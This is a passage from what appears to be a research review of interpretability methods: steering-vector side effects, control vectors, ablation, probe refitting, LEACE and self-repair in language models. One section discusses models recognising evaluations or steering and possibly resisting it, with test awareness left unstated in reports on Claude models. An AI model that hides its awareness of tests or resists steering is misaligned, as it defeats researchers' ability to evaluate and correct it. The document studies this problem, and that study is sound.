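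- a judge model's ratings of fluency and of relevance to the instruction;
- accuracy at following strict formatting instructions, and scores on tests of language understanding, knowledge and mathematics;
- success rates of jailbreaks, false refusals of harmless requests, two measures of social bias, and truthfulness.

For each measure, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts. They first reverse the measures where lower is better, so a positive result means that steering did damage.

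They tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 target concepts for the less resource-intensive measures and 50 for the more resource-intensive ones. One method was ordinary prompting, in which a language model writes a short instruction to express the concept. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also having greater side effects overall. The methods with the strongest effects also did the most damage. In the larger model, one method raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average degradation of 0.12. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the answers often expressed the concepts as well as in English, but they became less fluent and less relevant.

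An overall average can hide large side effects. A vector that makes a model refuse less will tend to increase successful jailbreaks, which counts as damage, and reduce false refusals, which counts as improvement. These changes partly cancel in the average even if both are large, so a study of user representations should report each measure separately.

Comparing steering with prompting could also help show whether steering caused the false answer about flights to Hawaii in Chen and colleagues' dashboard study. An experimenter could state in the prompt that the user has little money and ask the same question. If the model recommends cheaper flights but never denies that direct ones exist, the falsehood is probably an off-target effect of steering. If it gives the same false answer, the problem is in how the model treats such users. General benchmarks would be unlikely to settle this, because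 the false answer concerns one topic and one kind of user.

### A matched comparison

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length. They used a test with a clear outcome, whether a model follows a passage in the prompt that contradicts what it has memorised.

One experiment used 1,089 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B had answered correctly without a passage, and added passages containing a false answer. The steering vector was the average activation at the last token when the model gave the passage's answer, minus the average when it gave the memorised one. With this vector added at strength 20, the model gave the passage's answer, and not the memorised one, at a rate of 0.569. With a random vector of the same length the rate was 0.460, so the effect specific to the steering vector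 is the difference, 0.109.

This difference compares two steered models, so its meaning depends on the unsteered rate. If that rate were 0.46, the random vector would have done nothing and the chosen vector would have raised the rate by 0.109. If it were 0.52, the chosen vector would have raised the rate by only 0.049 and the random one would have lowered it by 0.060. In both cases the chosen vector's effect differs from the random one's, but the 0.109 is a gain over the unsteered model only in the first. A matched comparison should therefore report the unsteered rate along with the two steered rates.

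The denominator of a measured rate also has to stay fixed under steering. Many studies divide the number of answers that follow the passage by the number that follow either the passage or memory. Steering can change this denominator, for instance by making the model give more answers that follow neither. In Gupta and Gupta's audit, this shift changed one estimated effect by a factor of four, so for steered runs they divide by the number of questions chosen beforehand. The invented blackmail figures above contain the same error.

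Another of their results shows that fixing the denominator doesn't remove the side effect. They trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which made it follow passages more, then subtracted the steering vector at strength 50. The rate of following the passage fell to 0.425, compared with 0.701 for a random vector. But the share of answers that did not clearly follow either source was 0.41, compared with 0.27. If the 0.27 also comes from the random vector, then about half of the drop (0.14 of 0.276) came from answers becoming unclear, and only the other half from answers switching to the memorised one. A study of sycophancy could go wrong in the same way if steering turned agreement with the user into evasion and the experimenter counted that as honesty.

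The effective dose depends on the length of a model's activations, so matching the lengths of two vectors within one model doesn't make doses comparable across models. Activations had an average length of 103.7 in Qwen and 26.7 in Llama-3.2-3B, so a strength of 20 is about 19% of the average in Qwen and 75% in Llama. Gupta and Gupta found that strengths suited to Qwen severely damaged Llama's text, so they used lower ones for Llama. They also measured how far steering shifted the model's output probabilities and whether the model kept its general abilities. At a dose that passed all these checks, adding the vector to the original model reproduced 35% of the improvement from training.

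### Comparison vectors for users and raters

Random vectors had almost no effect in Ong and colleagues' experiments, while the bookshelf vector had a large effect in GLM-5. The models and tasks were different, but the type of vector may also have mattered. A random vector points mostly along directions in which natural activations hardly vary. The difference between the activations for two real sentences lies along directions in which natural activations do vary, and later layers are more likely to respond to it. A vector from an unrelated contrast is therefore usually a stricter control than a random vector.

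One comparison vector can't rule out every alternative. For a vector meant to represent the user's age, the useful ones are:

| Comparison vector | Conclusion if it changes the advice as much as the age vector |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Unrelated contrasts, such as top shelf and bottom shelf | Any difference between real sentences has the effect |
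| The age prompts with their labels shuffled | The data or the procedure has the effect, not the contrast in age |
| The user's gender or education | The effect isn't specific to age |
| Plain and technical style, or elaborate and terse answers | The age vector may be changing only the style |
| The age of the user's neighbour | The vector may represent age as a topic |

Yang and colleagues used the shuffled version as the random control in their benchmark. This control keeps the examples and the method of building the vector, and removes only the link between the examples and the concept. Averaging over shuffled examples tends to give a shorter vector, so the experimenter should rescale it to the length of the real one.

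The number of comparison vectors limits how strong the evidence can be. If the chosen vector is no different from n comparison vectors, the chance that it has the largest effect is 1 / (n + 1). That chance is one in two with one comparison vector, one in six with five, and 5% with 19. The experimenter should test every vector at the same layers, token positions and strengths, and with both signs. Tuning the strength for the chosen vector and then testing the others only at that strength would favour the chosen one.

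The outcomes need to be chosen as carefully as the vectors. A cross-effect matrix could have one row for each attribute steered (age, gender, education and status) and one column for each kind of answer that should depend on one of them, plus columns for factual accuracy, refusals and fluency. Steering age should change the advice that depends on age and change little else. The other entries need not all be zero, because a model may reasonably infer that a twelve-year-old has no degree. To separate such inferences from side effects, the experimenter can state the user's education in the prompt and check whether the change in the education column disappears.

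For a rater representation, the comparison vectors can be modeled on the evaluator-only and criterion-only vectors in the comments on *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, with another for the mere mention of grading. The outcomes measured should include the model's statements about tests and graders. In GLM-5, those statements showed that the bookshelf vector had effects beyond what its name suggests.

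### Whether the model detects steering

All these comparisons assume that the model doesn't react to being steered. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* conjectures that models may come to recognise steering and resist it. The argument is by analogy with evaluations, which models have quickly learned to recognise. In September 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that this ability complicated its tests of Sonnet 4.5, and by February 2026 it was a serious obstacle to testing Opus 4.6. Recognising an odd activation is quite different from recognising an odd scenario in a prompt, but steering does give the model something to recognise, since a steered model's activations almost never exactly match those of any prompt.

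A model detecting the steering would be a particular problem in experiments on test awareness. It could take the disturbance as a sign that researchers were testing it, which would restore the belief that the vector was meant to remove. The experimenter would then see little change in behaviour and might conclude that test awareness doesn't matter. In the GLM-5 results, only steering towards the top shelf made the model mention evaluation. A reaction to the disturbance itself should occur with both signs of the vector, so these results don't look like a case of detection.

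The same author suggests that steering against a known fact might do more harm than steering against an uncertain inference, such as whether the model is in an evaluation. An experimenter could test this with users who state their age and users who only imply it. If a user has written "I'm 70" and the experimenter steers the age representation towards twelve, the steered activations contradict text that later layers can still attend to. If the user's age is only implied, there is less to contradict. The experimenter could apply the same dose to both kinds of conversation and compare fluency, accuracy and any remarks by the model that something is wrong. If the damage is greater when users state their age, results from those conversations would overstate the side effects for other users.

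An easy first check is to ask both the steered and unsteered models whether they notice anything unusual. The unsteered model's answers show how often it reports a disturbance that isn't there. A "no" from the steered model is weaker evidence than a "yes", because Opus 4.6 left much of its test awareness unstated. A better safeguard is to change the user's messages instead of the activations and see whether the behaviour changes in the same way. This method has its own confounds, but it avoids artificial activations.

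## Whether an ablation removes the information it targets

Steering can show that a representation is sufficient for a behaviour. To test whether it is necessary, an experimenter removes it and checks whether the behaviour persists. Suppose someone ablates a chatbot's age direction and the chatbot still gives older and younger users different pension advice. Unless the ablation removed all the age information, the difference may still depend on the model's representation of age. A single direction may be only one of several places where the activations hold that information.

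### A property stored twice

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem with an activation of two numbers. The model writes a property y, either 0 or 1, into both, so the activation is h = (y, y). A probe trained on h happens to use the first number. Ablating the probe's direction, (1, 0), gives h′ = (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new probe trained on h′ can read y from the second number with no loss of accuracy.

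If later layers use the first number, the behaviour collapses and y looks necessary, but if they use the second, the behaviour doesn't change and y looks irrelevant. The activations still contain y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the behaviour depends on y. The experimenter can check whether y remains by *refitting the probe*, which means training a new one on the ablated activations. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one was, the information is still there.

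Jiang ran this check on small models trained to track a changing state. In the Parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the Dyck task, it reads brackets and reports how many are currently open. In the third task, it tracks how a series of swaps and rotations rearranges three objects. Jiang trained five kinds of network four times on each task, for 60 runs in total. The networks included a transformer and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. Each had four layers and activations of 128 numbers.

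After Jiang removed the probe's direction, refitted probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on Dyck and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on Parity. The effect on the task varied much more. On Dyck, the transformer's task accuracy fell by close to a third, while the main results show losses of at most 4.9% on Parity and the rearrangement task. However, an appendix lists losses of 19% and 32% for two of the networks on Parity, so the size of the effect on the task is uncertain, though the refitting result doesn't depend on it.

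An ablation can also have no effect because the activations hardly vary along the chosen direction. Experimenters often rescale activations so that each number varies equally, train a probe on them, and then convert the probe's weights back to the original scale. The conversion divides each weight by the spread of its number, which gives relatively more weight to numbers that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by 0.02%, but this doesn't show whether the model uses parity.

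*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applies the same check to probes for truth. Removing one direction left the information fully decodable, and removing up to eight directions still left probe accuracy between 0.91 and 1.00 at one of the two layers tested. The paper therefore treats the lack of a behavioural effect as inconclusive about whether the model uses the information.

### Removing every direction a probe can find

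If one direction is not enough, the experimenter can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. For a probe with one weight vector, this is directional ablation.
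3. Train a new probe on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

If the directions are unit vectors w₁, …, w_k at right angles to each other, removing them all gives h′ = h − Σ(h·wᵢ)wᵢ. In the two-number example, the first round removes the component along (1, 0) and the second removes the component along (0, 1). Both numbers are then zero for every input, so a third probe can't recover any information.

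In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this into a test of what a model uses. They ran the model on the projected activations and measured how much worse it did at its usual task. Jiang's second experiment is a version of this test that measures the loss of accuracy as a relative drop, (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance). A model that falls from 98% to 64% on a task where guessing gives 50% has a relative drop of 0.34 / 0.48, or about 0.71.

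Jiang also ran the test on Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a pretrained transformer, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Both models' activations have 768 numbers. The procedure removed at most 100 directions in the small models and 256 in the pretrained ones, even if a probe could still read the target. The table gives averages over four runs. The last column shows the drop after removing the same number of randomly chosen directions.

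| Model and task | Directions removed | Refitted probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative drop | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, Parity | 96 of 128 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Small transformer, Dyck | 100 of 128 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 140 of 768 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, Parity | 255 of 768 | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.013 |
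| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 256 of 768 | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck | 256 of 768 | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On Parity, both pretrained models lost most of their accuracy, although ablating a single direction had lowered it by at most a few per cent. Removing random subspaces did almost no damage. It did more on Dyck, especially in Pythia, because removing 256 directions takes out a third of the layer's dimensions, which can be destructive whichever directions are chosen. In the small models, 100 directions are most of the layer. The contrast was much clearer when Jiang removed only 32 directions from the small transformer on Dyck, where accuracy dropped by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

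Probe accuracy reached chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs before the limit, so most of these erasures were partial. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia's 0.71.

The large drops on Parity are not very surprising, because Jiang erased the answer to the task, at or near the last layer. In the pretrained Mamba, only a normalisation step and the output head follow that layer, and the head is itself a linear classifier. If no linear probe can recover the answer there, the head can hardly recover it either, so a complete erasure almost has to break the model. Parity is a good check on the method because the right conclusion is known in advance, and single-direction ablation did not lead to it. But the result is little evidence of how often a model needs information that is not itself the answer, such as a user's age.

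In one run that contradicts this reasoning, removing 23 directions from a small Mamba's last layer left a refitted probe at 0.514, close to chance, but the model still solved Parity perfectly. Perhaps the normalisation step, which divides by the vector's length, exposed information that linear probes miss, or the last probe failed to find information that was still linearly readable. A single run is not strong evidence that a model can do without the targeted information.

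### Damage unrelated to the target

Removing many directions may also destroy information unrelated to the target. Elazar and colleagues introduced two controls for this in experiments on BERT, an early language model that predicts words in a sentence. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the model back the correct label for each word, such as "noun" or "verb", and retrains the output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of that label is enough to explain the drop in performance.

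Removing coarse part-of-speech information from BERT meant removing 264 directions, which cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions cut it only to 89.7%, and giving BERT the part-of-speech labels back restored its accuracy fully. Other information was readable but unused. A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had finished using it in earlier layers.

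*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of these experiments and compares iterative nullspace projection with two methods that remove far fewer directions. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other words to the average activation of words in that class. LEACE uses the same averages but makes the smallest possible change to the activations. In the table, the first figure in each cell is BERT's accuracy after removing the property, and the second is its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. BERT's normal accuracy is 94.1%.

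| Property removed | Iterative nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7 / 4.7 (779 directions) | 79.5 / 94.0 (41) | 86.8 / 93.7 (41) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 (765) | 65.4 / 93.9 (45) | 71.0 / 94.0 (45) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 (240) | 86.9 / 94.1 (12) | 90.2 / 94.0 (12) |

Removing either of the first two properties with iterative nullspace projection did less damage than removing random directions, so this result provides no evidence that BERT uses those properties. The control was harsh, because BERT's activations have 768 numbers and removing 779 random directions deletes the entire vector. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property did more damage than removing random directions in every case.

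The older method can also make the effect of removing a property look much larger than it is. Removing fine part of speech with that method cut accuracy by 79.5 points, while removing it with mean projection cut accuracy by 28.7. Both methods left a linear probe close to chance, so the older method's additional 51-point loss must come from something besides the linearly readable property.

A control that removes the same number of random directions can still differ from the targeted ablation in other ways, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. In a space of d dimensions, k random directions account for on average about k/d of an activation's squared length. Directions picked out by a probe or a contrast usually account for more, so removing them changes the activation more. A stricter control would use random directions that account for an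 equal share. Jiang did this for single directions, choosing random ones along which the activations' variation was within 20% of that along the probe's direction. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy by at most 0.4% in relative terms. The subspace experiments match only the number of directions. As with comparison vectors for steering, the experimenter should draw several random subspaces rather than one.

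### When one direction is enough

*LEACE* (2023) narrows the objection to single-direction ablation. It proves that, for any of the usual convex loss functions, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a predictor that ignores the activations if and only if every class has the same average activation. Because the loss is convex, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss on that class's average activation. If all the classes share one average, the probe would therefore do at least as well by always giving its answer for that average.

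Removing the difference between the averages is therefore enough, and for an attribute with two values that difference is a single direction, v. In the two-number example, the average is (1, 1) when y = 1 and (0, 0) when y = 0, so v = (1, 1)/√2. Ablating v turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which deletes both copies of y, whereas ablating the probe's direction, (1, 0), deleted only one.

Jiang's result is a warning about ablating a probe's direction. It applies less to ablating the difference between two average activations, which experimenters often use as a steering vector. Parity has only two values, so removing one direction would have been enough to prevent linear decoding on the data used to fit it. The small models needed an average of 66 to 100 directions removed, which reflects the erasure method as well as the models' redundancy. One direction is guaranteed to be enough only for the layer,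 token positions and data used to compute the averages, so experimenters still need to refit the probe on new conversations.

The theorem also applies to ablations at more than full strength, such as those Yan and colleagues used to reduce personalised film recommendations. Ablating the difference between averages at α = 1 makes the two averages equal, but at α = 5 they differ again, in the opposite direction, and a linear probe could again tell the groups apart. Raising the strength above 1 doesn't erase the information more thoroughly, so the effects of doing so are evidence about reverse steering, not necessity.

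### Choosing a replacement value

An ablation has to leave some value in place of the one it removes. Directional ablation sets h·v to zero, but zero has no special meaning to the model. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value. Suppose that h·v is 10 for novices and 12 for experts, with equal numbers of each. The common replacements would have these effects:

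| Replacement | New value of h·v | Change for a novice | Change for an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | −12 |
| Mean over users | 11 | +1 | −1 |
| Value from a random user | 10 or 12 | 0 or +2 | 0 or −2 |

Setting h·v to zero removes the difference between the groups, but it also shifts h·v for every user by five or six times that difference. If the answers get worse, the reason may be that the model works properly only when h·v is around 11, whoever the user is. The experimenter can avoid this shift by replacing h with h − (h·v − m)v, where m is the mean of h·v over all users. LEACE also leaves the overall mean of h unchanged.

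The mean, 11, may be a value that later layers never received during training, because no user in the example has it. The mean also depends on which users the experimenter averages over. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a value with its mean deletes only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every conversation in the set comes from an adult, the ablated activation may still mark the user as an adult.

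Resampling, which copies the value from another input, uses only values that occur naturally. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled choice. However, the copied value may not fit with the rest of the activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case in which natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the circle's edge, gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre. In a chatbot, resampling could put a pensioner's age value into an activation that also represents a schoolchild's vocabulary. An activation outside the natural range may not affect later layers differently, but the experimenter can't assume this.

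Mean ablation and resampling can also give different results for the same model. *The Hydra Effect* describes the distinction as one between using the average activation and averaging the effects of many activations. Suppose a later layer computes (h·v − 11)², and its output is 1 for every novice and every expert. Resampling h·v leaves the output at 1, which correctly indicates that the output doesn't depend on the user's expertise. Replacing h·v with its mean changes the output to 0, which wrongly suggests that it does.

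*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a fourth option, searching for the constant that harms the model's performance least. Any remaining damage is then unlikely to come from a badly chosen constant. For a claim about how a chatbot treats different users, the mean and resampling are better starting points than zero because they target the differences between users. If mean ablation and resampling give different results, the experimenter should report both.

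### Information that survives a linear erasure

All these erasure methods protect only against linear probes. Ravfogel and colleagues tested theirs on word embeddings, vectors that each represent a single word. A linear classifier could separate words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the same projected vectors still reached 85.0%. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might be able to use information that a linear probe can't detect.

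Information can also survive within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a dataset in which no linear classifier can predict gender overall, but one can still predict it among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise distinguishes erasing an attribute across a whole dataset from erasing it within each category of a task. Suppose h·v is +1 for older users asking about pensions and younger users asking about games, and −1 for the other two combinations. With equal numbers of each, h·v averages 0 for both older and younger users, so LEACE would not remove v. But within the pension questions, h·v perfectly predicts whether the user is older or younger, and a later layer that handles those questions could use it. An experimenter studying pension advice should therefore refit the linear probe on pension conversations and try a nonlinear one too.

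### Applying the test to users

Jiang did not test user representations, which would be harder to erase without removing other information. In the tracking tasks, the target follows exact rules and the experimenter knows its value at every step. A user's age, however, correlates with vocabulary, health, income and choice of topic. The difference between the average activations for older and younger users includes all of these, as does any subspace found by probing for age. If ablating that subspace changes the model's pension advice, the model may have relied on information about retirement plans rather than age.

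The experimenter could apply Elazar and colleagues' second control by ablating the subspace, then adding back only the part of the difference that remains when users differ in age but write about the same things in the same style. If the original advice returns, the model had probably lost the age information. If it doesn't, the ablation removed something else that the advice depends on. Stating the age in the prompt would be simpler, but the ablation might remove that information too.

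A missing effect is also hard to interpret, because the ablation may have left some of the targeted information in place. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that removing directions linked to sycophancy changed behaviour by less than 7%, but probes could still recover some forms of sycophancy from what remained. Even when an ablation erases the information completely at one layer, it may reappear at later ones. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered it with accuracies only 6 to 13 points below normal. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. In one of these models, Ouro, removing one direction in the second pass left all 42 answers intact, while removing ten left only 6 intact. The paper attributes this to a form of self-repair,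 in which the next pass can rebuild what a narrow ablation removes.

A chatbot can recover a user's age in a similar way, by attending again to a message such as "I'm 70". *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which erases the attribute at every layer in turn, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier ones have already changed. To scrub a user attribute, the experimenter would also have to erase it at every token position that carries it, including those in the user's own messages. The refitted probes should cover the same layers and positions, since a probe at the ablated layer alone could fail to detect the user's age even if the next layer represents it again.

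## How other pathways compensate for an ablated component

An ablation can remove all information about the user's age from a component and still leave the chatbot's advice unchanged. The component may not have influenced the advice, or the rest of the network may have compensated for the ablation.

A model can compensate for an ablated component in several ways. In *standing redundancy*, two routes carry the user's age on ordinary inputs, and either alone is enough. A *backup* does little until something damages the main route. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activation vector before each layer and again before the output, can also amplify whatever an ablation leaves behind, without any component taking over.

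### Either-or circuits

In the earlier "or" circuit, a chatbot simplifies its answer if signal A or signal B is on. If both signals carry the user's age, the circuit is a case of standing redundancy. Suppose the signals come from two attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, and each head outputs 1 for a child and 0 for an adult. An experimenter can ablate the heads in a child's conversation by setting their outputs to 0, or copy their outputs from the child's conversation into an adult's.

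| Run | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's conversation, unchanged | 1 | 1 | Simple |
| A taken out | 0 | 1 | Simple |
| B taken out | 1 | 0 | Simple |
| Both taken out | 0 | 0 | Full |
| Adult's conversation, unchanged | 0 | 0 | Full |
| Child's A put in | 1 | 0 | Simple |
| Child's B put in | 0 | 1 | Simple |

Ablating both heads removes the behaviour, but ablating only one does not, so someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Activating one head at a time in the adult's conversation shows that both do. The results differ because B compensates for the loss of A in the child's conversation, but is inactive in the adult's conversation and so can't mask A's effect.

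If B were a backup, it would be off in the child's conversation while the model was intact and switch on only when A was removed. Removing heads would give the same answers as in the table, but copying B's output from the child's conversation into the adult's would have no effect, because the copied value would be 0. Recording B before and after removing A would also distinguish a backup from a head that was already active alongside A.

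### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, put a number on compensation. A component's *direct effect* is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token by going straight to the model's output step, without passing through later components. Ablation typically reduces the direct effect to about zero. If nothing else changed, the score would fall by the whole direct effect, so any shortfall counts as self-repair:

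self-repair = change in the score + direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 2.0 and removing it lowers the score by 0.6, the self-repair is −0.6 + 2.0 = 1.4. Later changes in the model therefore make up for 70% of the direct effect.

This formula misses the compensation in the either-or circuit. Head A acts only through the component that simplifies the answer, so its direct effect is zero. Removing it doesn't change the score either, so the self-repair is 0 + 0 = 0, although B has compensated for A completely. A user representation in the middle layers probably also works mostly through later components, so a self-repair of zero is no evidence that it lacks a substitute. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their work.

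### The Hydra effect and self-repair on ordinary text

Researchers first saw compensation in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model had to complete sentences by choosing the correct name from two. When they ablated the attention heads that copied the correct name, other heads began to copy it.

*The Hydra Effect* followed this up in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. It replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer. The late MLP layers, which process each token position separately, had been lowering the answer's score and now lowered it less. When a middle layer was removed, these changes together restored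 about 70% of the lost score. The discoverers of the backup heads had suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

The paper also describes two toy circuits, illustrated here with made-up numbers. In both, an early component adds 2 to the score. In the *erasure* circuit, a later component subtracts whatever the early one added, so the total is 0. In the *self-repair* circuit, the later component adds nothing while the early one is intact and adds 2 when it is missing, so the total is 2. Removing the early component leaves both totals unchanged, and the formula gives a self-repair of 2 whether the later component stops opposing the answer or takes over from the early one.

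Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text, over a million tokens of the model's training data. They also tested other Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. On the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score rose when they ablated a head that had been raising it.

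Part of the repair came from small sets of neurons in the last MLP layer. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of the neurons that contributed most to the repair had been lowering the correct token's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation, as in the erasure circuit. The neurons involved varied with the text, so an experimenter can't identify them once and disable them for all inputs.

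There is also evidence that some heads can take over an ablated head's function. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small copy names on some other text even without any ablation. When researchers gave them the input that the main heads normally receive, they began copying names on the original task too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the earliest does it and signals to the others that it is done. They call this idea speculative and note that some basic kinds of head don't seem to have substitutes.

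### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Self-repair appeared even for heads in the last layer of models where only normalisation and the output step follow. Normalisation divides the activation vector by a factor S proportional to its length. If the factor after the ablation is S′, the score s changes by

Δs = (S/S′ − 1)s + (S/S′)ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, because the head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of it. S/S′ is then above 1, and the remaining score gets larger.

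Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 2.0 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 2.0 = −1.84 instead of −2.0, so the self-repair is 0.16, or 8% of the direct effect. If the direct effect were 0.3, the same rescaling would produce a self-repair of 0.194, or 65%. So the share repaired depends heavily on the size of the direct effect, even when the mechanism is the same.

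Rushing and Nanda found that layer normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers, a figure they treat as a rough indication. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging so that extreme values would not dominate. They acknowledge that the 30% could partly reflect a minority of tokens on which normalisation repaired more than the entire direct effect. The paper also gives 30% as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect. For the head with a direct effect of 2.0 and self-repair of 1.4, normalisation would account for 0.6 under the first definition and 0.42 under the second.

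The replacement value matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation.

### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent repair is opposition that was already present in the undamaged model. They call a component that opposes an earlier one a *counterweight*. Removing the earlier component leaves the counterweight with less to oppose, so the score falls by less than expected even though no backup has switched on.

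How later components compensate affects what an ablation can show about normal use. Removing the head with a direct effect of 2.0 lowers the score by only 0.6. If the later components are counterweights, they subtract 1.4 in ordinary runs, so the head's net contribution is 0.6. The ablation measures this correctly, and the direct effect overstates the head's importance. If the later components are backups, they add 1.4 only when the head is removed. The head then contributes the full 2.0 in ordinary runs, and the ablation understates its importance.

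Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families on judging whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

They then changed the core by controlled amounts. For a core neuron, let m be the average of its values on the two statements in a pair, and Δ its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. Any replacement value v has a position

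λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its own value, at λ = 0 it has the average of the two statements' values, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the other statement. The dose is (1 − λ)/2 times the natural difference.

At each position, they measured how much a later component r supported the right verdict. They replaced r's activation with its activation on the other statement, with the core changed by the same amount there too, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. Their claim is that this contribution follows a straight line between λ = −1 and λ = 1:

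E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the contribution at λ = 0 and γ is a fixed slope, which is negative for a counterweight and positive for a *relay*, a component that passes on the core's signal.

A backup that switches on only after enough damage would not follow a straight line. The table gives invented contributions for three components.

| Component | λ = 1 (undamaged) | λ = ½ | λ = 0 | λ = −½ | λ = −1 |
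|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight (own = 1, γ = −3) | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Gradual backup (own = 3, γ = −3) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Backup that switches on below λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

At λ = −1, the core pushes towards the wrong verdict. The counterweight still pushes against the core, so it pushes towards the right verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to the results at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. For the switching backup in the table, such a line would predict 1.75 at −½ instead of 3, an error of 42% of the component's range. In the experiment, the median error was 9%, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the two test values, depending on the model. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 negative and 16 positive).

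This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. But the gradual backup in the table also follows a straight line, and it involves no opposition in the undamaged model. Evidence that a component is releasing earlier opposition must therefore also include a negative contribution at λ = 1. Many of the components had one. For example, one Gemma neuron went from −2.1 in the undamaged model to +3.9 as the core changed. Others had little effect in the undamaged model, but they still count as "counterweights" because the paper defines the term by the slope.

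Two further results support a fixed connection between the components. The size of the slope correlated (0.55 to 0.82) with how closely the later component's input weights matched the core's output, a measure calculated without running the model. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes checked. The 4.5% figure doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because it concerns neurons in a true-or-false task and is a percentage of a different total.

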